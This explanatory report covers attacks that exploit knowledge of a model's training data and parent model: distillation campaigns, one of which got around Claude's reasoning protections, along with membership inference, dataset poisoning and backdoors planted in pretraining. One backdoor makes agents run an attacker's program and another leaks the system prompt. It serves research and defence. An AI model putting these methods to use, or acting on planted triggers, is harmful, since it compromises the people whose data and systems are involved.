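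In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar accusations against six companies. It extended the accusations to cover OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses the technique.

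Anthropic has a stake in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Outsiders can't check how it linked particular accounts to particular firms. They also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the exchanges improved the resulting models, because the companies also trained them on other data.

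If the accounts are broadly right, though, they suggest that keeping a model's design secret doesn't prevent copying. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture or parameters, but Financial Express notes that distillation doesn't require them. The companies were trying to give their own models abilities such as coding and using software tools, so they didn't need a copy with the same internal design.

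Some information did help them, but Anthropic could hardly have kept most of it secret. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Knowledge of the safeguards may have been more sensitive. Infobae reports that Moonshot replayed material from one session in another to get around protections meant to keep Claude's reasoning private. An internal document explaining those protections would probably have helped Moonshot more than a diagram of Claude's layers.

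Copying a model doesn't always require an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A company that checks its customers' identities and watches for suspicious patterns can close the accounts of people copying its model, but the customers who produced those logs may have been using the model normally.

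## Using similar data to test what a model was trained on

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, mainly threatens the people described in that data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to work out doses of a medicine, using records of patients who all have a certain disease. Anyone who can show that the training data included a neighbour's record learns that the neighbour has the disease.

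Anyone can download and search the insurer's public collection of accident claims, so this attack would be worthwhile only for the six years of closed claim files. The attacker must already have the record they want to test, such as a copy of an old claim.

A model is often more confident about its training records than about new ones. The gap is usually wider if the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of those records that don't apply elsewhere. But a model may also be confident about a record because the record is easy to classify. To tell these cases apart, an attacker needs to know how confident similar models are about the same record when they have trained on it and when they haven't. The attacker can find out by training such models, which requires a related dataset.

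### The shadow-model method

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a general method using shadow models. A shadow model is a surrogate whose training records the attacker knows because the attacker chose them.

1. The attacker collects records similar to those the target's developers used.
2. He trains several shadow models on different samples of these records. He uses the target's type of algorithm or, if the target came from a commercial training service, the same service.
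3. He sends each shadow model the records it trained on and an equal number of new ones, and labels its answers "in" or "out".
4. He trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
5. He sends the target the record he is interested in, and gives the target's answer to the attack model.

Only the last step involves the deployed model, and it takes one query, so limiting how often each user can query the model does little to prevent the attack. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends such limits, partly to slow down membership inference, but makes an exception for attackers who can use a similar model instead.

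Shokri and colleagues tested the method on a model that Google's training service had built from 10,000 shoppers' records. Each record listed which of 600 products a shopper had bought, and the model sorted shoppers into 100 types. Half the test records were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the table, precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members, and recall is the share of members that the attack found.

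| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real records of other shoppers | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Invented records, based on how often shoppers bought each product | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Invented records, found by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |

The attacker made the records in the last row by changing random records until the target classified them confidently. This took about 156 queries per record, or roughly 4.7 million for the 30,000 records in the test. A suitable dataset would have saved the attacker nearly all of those queries.

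The attacker's data doesn't have to be very accurate. In a test on people's movements around Bangkok, the attack's precision was 67.8% with real data, 66.6% when the researchers replaced a tenth of the values with random ones, and 61.3% when they replaced a fifth. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later simplified the method to a single shadow model. In that version, the attacker didn't need to know the target model's structure but still had data from the same distribution as its training data.

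The shopping model was an easy target. It had overfitted, classifying about 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. The attack's precision fell to 50.5%, no better than guessing, against a model from the same service that sorted shoppers into only two types. That model had overfitted much less, so the smaller number of types may not fully explain the drop.

The insurer's model has only three categories, and outsiders never see its confidence. When a similar shopping model that the researchers trained themselves returned only the most likely type, without its confidence, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%.

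### The likelihood-ratio attack

An attack can be right fairly often on average and still fail to identify any one person with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training data whenever the target model's loss on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most certain.

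They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack found none of the members and Shokri and colleagues' method found 0.3% of them.

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, adjusts for how hard each record is. Let p be a model's confidence in the correct answer for the record. The attacker converts it to a score,

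φ = log(p / (1 − p)),

because such scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. The scores of the first group have mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and those of the second have mean μ_out and variance σ²_out. He then queries the target, gets the score φ, and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

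where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, he concludes that the record was in the training data.

On the CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories, it identified 27.6%. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record being tested, so the attacker can train them before knowing which records to test. It identified at most a fifth fewer training records.

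### How poorly matched data changes the answer

In an invented example, both groups of shadow models have a variance of 1. Models that trained on a certain claim have a mean score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and models that didn't have a mean of 1, or 73%. The target's score is 3. Then

Λ = exp(−(3 − 3)²/2) / exp(−(3 − 1)²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4.

The target's score is 7.4 times as likely if the claim was in its training data as if it wasn't. An attacker who initially put the chance at 50% should now raise it to 88%, while one who started at 10% should raise it only to 45%.

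Now suppose he trained the shadow models on poorly matched data, which put the mean for non-members at 2. The target hasn't changed and still gives a score of 3, but

Λ = exp(0) / exp(−(3 − 2)²/2) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data can raise that estimate only to 62% after the test, and an estimate of 10% rises only to 15%. A precise description of the training data is valuable to the attacker because he can use it to choose the right data for comparison.

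The loss is greater if he wants very few false positives. With the correct mean of 1, he would flag scores above about 4.1 to keep false positives at 0.1%, and would find 14% of members. With the wrong mean of 2, he would set the threshold at about 5.1 and find fewer than 2%.

Poor data can also make an attacker too confident. If the data led him to estimate the mean for non-members as 0, Λ would be about 90. Someone who has read the insurer's blog post might make this mistake, because the post doesn't mention the closed claim files. He would train his shadow models on the public collection alone, and they might have low confidence on a kind of claim that is common only in the closed files. The insurer's model would sort such a claim with high confidence whether or not that claim was in its training data, so he could wrongly conclude that it was.

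### Experiments with the wrong data or design

The attacker doesn't need any of the target's training records. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CINIC-10, which combines the CIFAR-10 pictures with similar ones from a larger collection, ImageNet. LiRA worked equally well whether or not the shadow models' data overlapped with the target's. Keeping training records secret therefore gives an organisation little protection if it describes them well enough for outsiders to find similar ones.

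LiRA's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates fell when the target had trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures and the shadow models on the ImageNet ones. Its average performance across all thresholds improved, however, which Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports a test of the reverse case, in which the attacker used CIFAR-10 pictures and the target used ImageNet pictures. Every individual attack did significantly worse than with matched data, though a combination of several attacks was less affected.

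The attack works even less well when the attacker's data lacks a whole category. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) tested shadow models trained without any records from one of the target's classes. For records of that class, the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives dropped sharply, often below that of an attack that used no shadow models and applied one threshold to every record. If the public collection of accident claims contains no proven frauds, an attacker using it would have this problem when testing claims from the fraud team's pile.

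Knowing the architecture seems to matter less. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ready-made CIFAR-10 model, ResNet-34, using shadow models from the same family but a different size, the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell only from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also had little effect. The training detail that mattered most was augmentation, which is how developers shift, mirror or partly cover pictures to get more training examples. An attacker might find the augmentation settings in a settings file or the methods section of a paper.

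*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports tests on models of linked data in which the attacker used the wrong architecture and optimiser and trained on a larger share of the data than the target had. Together, these errors weakened every attack, but the tests don't show which mattered most because all three were introduced at once.

### Targets that overfit less

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests made the attack look too strong. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and attacked each with 256 shadow models.

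| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.52% | 0.065% |

The better-protected models were also more accurate, so the developers would have had good reason to train them that way anyway. Fine-tuning a public model seems to protect the people in the fine-tuning data, although it can make the resulting model more vulnerable to transfer attacks. But the pretrained model also had a different architecture, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the last improvement.

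Even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags when members are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 records were in the training data, an attacker with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 99 records. By the table's figures, the attacker would correctly flag about 103 with the original training, 27 with the stronger measures and 5 with the pretrained model. With the pretrained model, about one flag in twenty would be correct.

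A real attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which of the target's scores belong to members. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the rate averaged 0.033% against the model with stronger measures. If one record in ten was a member, 91% of the flagged records were members, but this fell to 67% if one in a hundred was. The flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with different random choices.

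Even these figures may be too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing all the shadow models' training sets from one fixed pool, as researchers commonly do, makes records look more vulnerable than they are. It also shows that a false-positive rate calculated from many people's combined scores isn't accurate for each individual. For someone with an unusual record, the risk of being wrongly identified as part of the training data could be higher than the overall rate.

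### Language models

Most researchers can't afford to train even one large language model, let alone 128 shadow models. Early attacks therefore used simpler signals, such as the model's loss on a text or on slightly altered versions of it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks often did no better than guessing.

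In controlled tests, where members (texts the model was trained on) and non-members came from the same source, the attacks barely beat guessing. Some earlier tests had reported an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. But those tests used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. An attack could score well by picking up references to recent events, without detecting anything about what the model was trained on. A difference in topic between the two groups would cause the same problem.

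Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether language models resist membership inference or the early attacks were weak. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-like models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. Their attacker used LiRA with 128 shadow models that had the target's architecture. Each shadow model was trained on a random half of the pool that the target's texts came from, which is about as close a match to the target's training data as an outsider could get.

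With ordinary training, in which a model sees each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Size didn't reliably predict the AUC, because a model with 604 million parameters scored 0.654. But when the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, larger models leaked more.

Repeated training on the same data made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth. Long texts and texts used late in training were also easier to identify.

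The attack could still pick out some texts fairly reliably. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 had been in its training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But membership inference didn't let the researchers recover the texts themselves. When they gave the model the opening of each text, even the easiest would have needed over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next few dozen words.

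For the largest commercial models, the cost of training shadow models probably protects the training data more than secrecy about it does. Attacking the insurer's model would cost much less, because an attacker who knows its parent model can download it and fine-tune many copies on public claims. Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues' tests suggest that this raises the risk, though they trained models from scratch. However, Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier research in which fine-tuned language models such as BERT resisted the attack fairly well. The insurer knows which claims it used, so it could test how vulnerable its own model is by running LiRA on it.

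### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let T be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. T is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S].

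The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that training would produce almost the same range of models with or without the record.

This limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. The true-positive rate can't be more than e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members. The likelihood ratio can't exceed e^ε either, so with ε = 1, a correctly calculated ratio couldn't reach the 7.4 (about e²) in the earlier example.

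The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the architecture, the final parameters and every other record in the training data, as long as the random numbers used in training stay secret. An organisation with a small ε could therefore publish an exact description of its dataset without raising this ceiling.

Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, it calculates a gradient for each record separately, shortens any that exceed a maximum length, and adds random noise to their sum. The noise hides what any one record contributed. In practice the guarantee has a second number, δ, which allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit.

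Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about people in general. If a model learns that a certain symptom usually indicates a certain disease, it can reveal something about patients whose records the developers never used. The standard definition protects individual records, not all of a person's records together, so a customer with five claims in the files has weaker protection. If ε is 1 for each claim, including all five can change the probability of any given output by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

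The noise slows training and makes the model less accurate. Jebreel and Sánchez consider a guarantee meaningful only if ε is 1 or less, and say that the loss of accuracy has kept many developers from using the method. Carlini and colleagues found preliminary evidence that guarantees too weak to mean much in theory might still stop LiRA at low false-positive rates. If this holds up, developers could get some practical protection with less noise.

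Ordinary measures against overfitting are less demanding but don't guarantee protection. When Shokri and colleagues added a moderate penalty on large parameters to their shopping model, its accuracy rose from 66% to 72% and the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but also lowered the model's to 63%. On hospital records, reducing the attack's accuracy to 52% lowered the model's from 55% to 35%.

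With differential privacy, the insurer's model would probably lose the most accuracy on rare claims. If a new type of fraud appears in only four claim files, the model has to learn it from those four, and noise that hides each file's contribution could easily hide the fraud as well.

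## Tampering with a known dataset or parent model

An attacker who knows a dataset's name can test whose records are in it, and might also be able to change its contents. Suppose the insurer's engineers plan to retrain their model next year on the latest version of the public collection of accident claims. A fraudster who gets doctored records into the collection before the engineers download it can influence what the next model learns about, say, claims from a particular garage.

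To tamper with a dataset, an attacker needs to know not only its name but also where the records are stored, who can change them and when the engineers will make their copy. Maintainers tend to publish all of this because honest users need it too, and a poisoner can use the same page to choose where to attack. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so that require little skill or money.

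### Buying the addresses on a published list

Some image datasets are too big to distribute cheaply, or contain images that the maintainers have no right to copy. The maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, is one example.

The websites on the list can change even though the list stays the same. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. People who download the dataset after that get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the later users see different pictures at the same address.

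In 2022, the researchers checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. The table shows six of those datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
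| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

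An attacker may need fewer than 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. They picked pictures whose domains could have been bought for $1,000 in total, and kept the original captions because a real attacker couldn't change them. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the specific wrong label they wanted. In a second test, they made a filter for unsuitable images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

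The researchers bought six domains for each dataset but did not poison anything that other people would use. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error. They used the requests to count over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. A notice on each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it lapse by accident. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method, and found none.

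Maintainers can prevent the attack with checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainers publish one for each picture, and the user's download program discards any picture that doesn't match its checksum. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added checksums, and the researchers wrote an optional check for the most popular download program.

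The drawback of checksums is that websites often change pictures for harmless reasons, such as shrinking them to save space. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a picture to pass it. Checksums also only help if download programs check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had checksums, but nearly all the download programs for those datasets ignored them.

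This attack depends on the published list. Someone who knew only that a model was trained on 400 million web images couldn't tell which expired domains to buy. But the maintainers can't keep the list secret, because it is all they distribute.

### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to collect its live pages with automatic programs, so it publishes regular snapshots (complete copies) for them. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if a false sentence is on a page when Wikipedia copies it, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

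When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, copying started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, and Wikipedia published the starting time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t′₀ the start of the previous one, and t′ the time at which a program copied the article for the previous one. If it reached the article seven hours and forty minutes after the start last time, it will probably take about as long next time. Wikipedia doesn't publish t′, but it does publish the time of every edit. The attacker can estimate t′ by checking which edits to that article and its neighbours got into the previous snapshot. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

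An editor may remove the attacker's edit before the article is copied, but an edit made too late misses the snapshot. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Edit limits and blocks on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

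Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from 18 months of public editing records. They made no edits, because testing the attack on the live site would have harmed its maintainers.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker can't tell when to edit a given article. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). An attacker could defeat this by using new accounts to restore the edit whenever an editor removed it. Another defence is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth of its current level. Neither defence helps if no editor notices the false statement, which is more likely on quiet pages and in languages with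 few editors.

This attacker, unlike someone buying expired domains, hardly needs a description of the model's training data. Over 75% of the words used to train BERT came from Wikipedia, and many later datasets include it, so anyone would guess that a language model had learned from it. The attacker does need the timetable, but a random order would make it useless, and nothing else would have to be hidden.

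### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage of a bigger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

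They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training text was over 20 times as long as the smallest's. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

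A hundred documents didn't work reliably on any model, but 250 worked on models of all four sizes. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish does limited harm. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Their study doesn't show that 250 documents in the pretraining data could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. The researchers did teach a finished chat model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, but they did so during fine-tuning. There, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

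The study also doesn't show whether the gibberish would have survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a model that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger gradually stopped doing so as the researchers continued training it on clean text. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

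The researchers also inserted the poisoned documents themselves. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting documents into the data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough of them. An attacker who was certain to get one web page into the data could make that page longer. A description of the dataset may help an attacker get documents in.

### Poisoning without knowing the dataset

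An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect can try a very large number of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in the training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a recent web crawl. The software that turns pages into plain text kept 71.9% of their test comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance is therefore

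0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with software that automates this. The real number may be higher because Graf and colleagues used stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so they couldn't count the comments that spam protection would have blocked.

An attacker can safely guess that the developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplied 97% of the documents in one large open training collection, Dolma 3, and all of those in two others. More detail from the developers might still help, because an attacker could test comments on their filters if those were public. If testing raised the share of comments that pass from 5.5% to a hypothetical 22%, the attacker would need only a quarter as many pages. Graf and colleagues leave open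 how much such information would help in practice.

They also tested whether such comments change a model. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.1% of the training text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary instruction training reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

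Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that larger models kept more of the behaviour they had learned from poisoned text. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned text taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. The largest agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that included such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent.

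The attacker in this test knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or its later training. This seriously weakened documents that imitated conversations with an agent, because the attacker couldn't know what format the developers would use. Those documents worked on only 3.2% of requests. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, so the more effective method also depended less on knowing the specification.

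This shows that harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive clean later training. However, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, Hu and colleagues got the command on 1.4% of requests.

### Faults inherited from a parent

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Developers who fine-tune a parent model with a backdoor may inherit it without noticing. Their own examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct the behaviour.

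Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well a backdoor survives further training. They trained three coding models to upload a file of login details to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples and continued with reinforcement learning. Before this further training, the trigger worked every time. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, in 100 tests per model.

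| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | And after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | And after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. To see why some of it survives, let L be the loss on the hidden behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples, and η the size of a training step. After one small clean step,

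L_new ≈ L_old − η (g_b · g_c).

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. An attacker therefore wants a low L to begin with and gradients that point in similar directions, and Zhan and colleagues trained the strengthened version to have both. They assumed that the attacker knew the developer's kind of task and the software around the agent, but had none of the developer's data. A company's engineering blog might well mention both the task and the software.

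*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a case closer to the insurer's. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean parent, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

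An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without knowing who will download it. To use the trigger later, he needs to find products built from the model, and he could learn of one from a post like the insurer's. Without such a post, he could try the trigger on many products. This is easy on a public chatbot, but on the insurer's website he would have to file another claim for each attempt.

### Subliminal learning

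A model can also pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
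3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also tried students built from a different model than the teacher. They found that a trait passes through number lists mostly when both models have the same parent, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). This suggests that the numbers don't contain information about cats that any model could learn.

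They also proved that, under suitable conditions, a single training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same parameters (as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

An invented model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates the idea. Its output when continuing a list is a + 2b, and a higher b also makes it like cats more. The teacher and student have the same a, but the teacher's b is 1 higher, so its output is 2 higher. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises both a and b, because increasing either one raises the output, and the student comes to like cats more. If a student from a different parent had an output of a − 2b that was also too low, training would raise a but lower b, and that student would come to like cats less.

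For a model with many parameters, let v be the small parameter change that turned the shared parent into the teacher, and let J be the table of rates at which the outputs change with each parameter. If the student starts as a copy of the parent, its outputs differ from the teacher's by about Jv. A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJv, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this direction with v is ‖Jv‖², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers chose. The argument doesn't show how much of the trait the student picks up, and it fails if the student started from other parameters, because its J would be different.

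Later experiments suggest that a shared parent helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen model wrote a million number lists. After training on them, a student from the same parent named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once.

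Other traits cross between model families more easily. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to identify as another model. The data it generated contained none of the names, but a Gemma student trained on that data ranked the false identity first for all five identities tested. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that preferences carried by ordinary text also pass between families.

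The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small LoRA add-on. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one, close to the 8.9% before training.

### A supplier who knows the parent

Suppose the insurer pays an outside firm for artificial claims to train its model on, and a dishonest employee there wants the model to favour a certain garage. If he knows which parent model the insurer uses, he can download it, give it that preference and have it write claims that never mention the garage. The insurer could read every claim without finding anything wrong. Knowing the system prompt and whether the engineers use LoRA would also help him.

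No model in these experiments passed on a preference about whom to pay. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour, or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, can also spread through harmless-looking data. Transfer was strongest when the teacher and the model that wrote the data belonged to the same family, but it was still substantial when they didn't.

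If the employee doesn't know the parent model, he has to guess. If he supplies number lists, guessing the wrong model family could reduce the effect from more than half of the answers to a few percent, so knowing the parent's name would help him a lot. He could find it in a blog post or in a public bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The name matters less if he supplies ordinary text, which can carry a preference from one model family to another.

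The insurer has a similar reason to ask which model wrote the data it buys. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that a hidden bias is harder to find when the source model is unknown. An investigator who knows the model can generate comparable data with a clean version of it and subtract the model's normal style, which makes any remaining bias easier to see.

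## What developers must publish, and what openness gives defenders

The insurer chose to name its parent model on a blog, but European law requires some developers to publish their parent model's name and a description of their training data. The same law reserves more detailed information for business customers and regulators.

### Who receives what under the EU's AI Act

The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the legal text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must

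- write technical documentation about the model, its training and its testing, and hand it over if the authorities request it;
- inform firms that want to build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that firms building on a model must receive. The table compares the three audiences.

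| Information | The public | Firms building on the model | The AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary, with a very broad size range | Type, provenance and method of curation | Also the number of data points and how the provider selected them |
| Architecture and number of parameters | No duty | Yes | Yes, with the main design choices |
| Training method and computing power | No duty | No duty | Yes |

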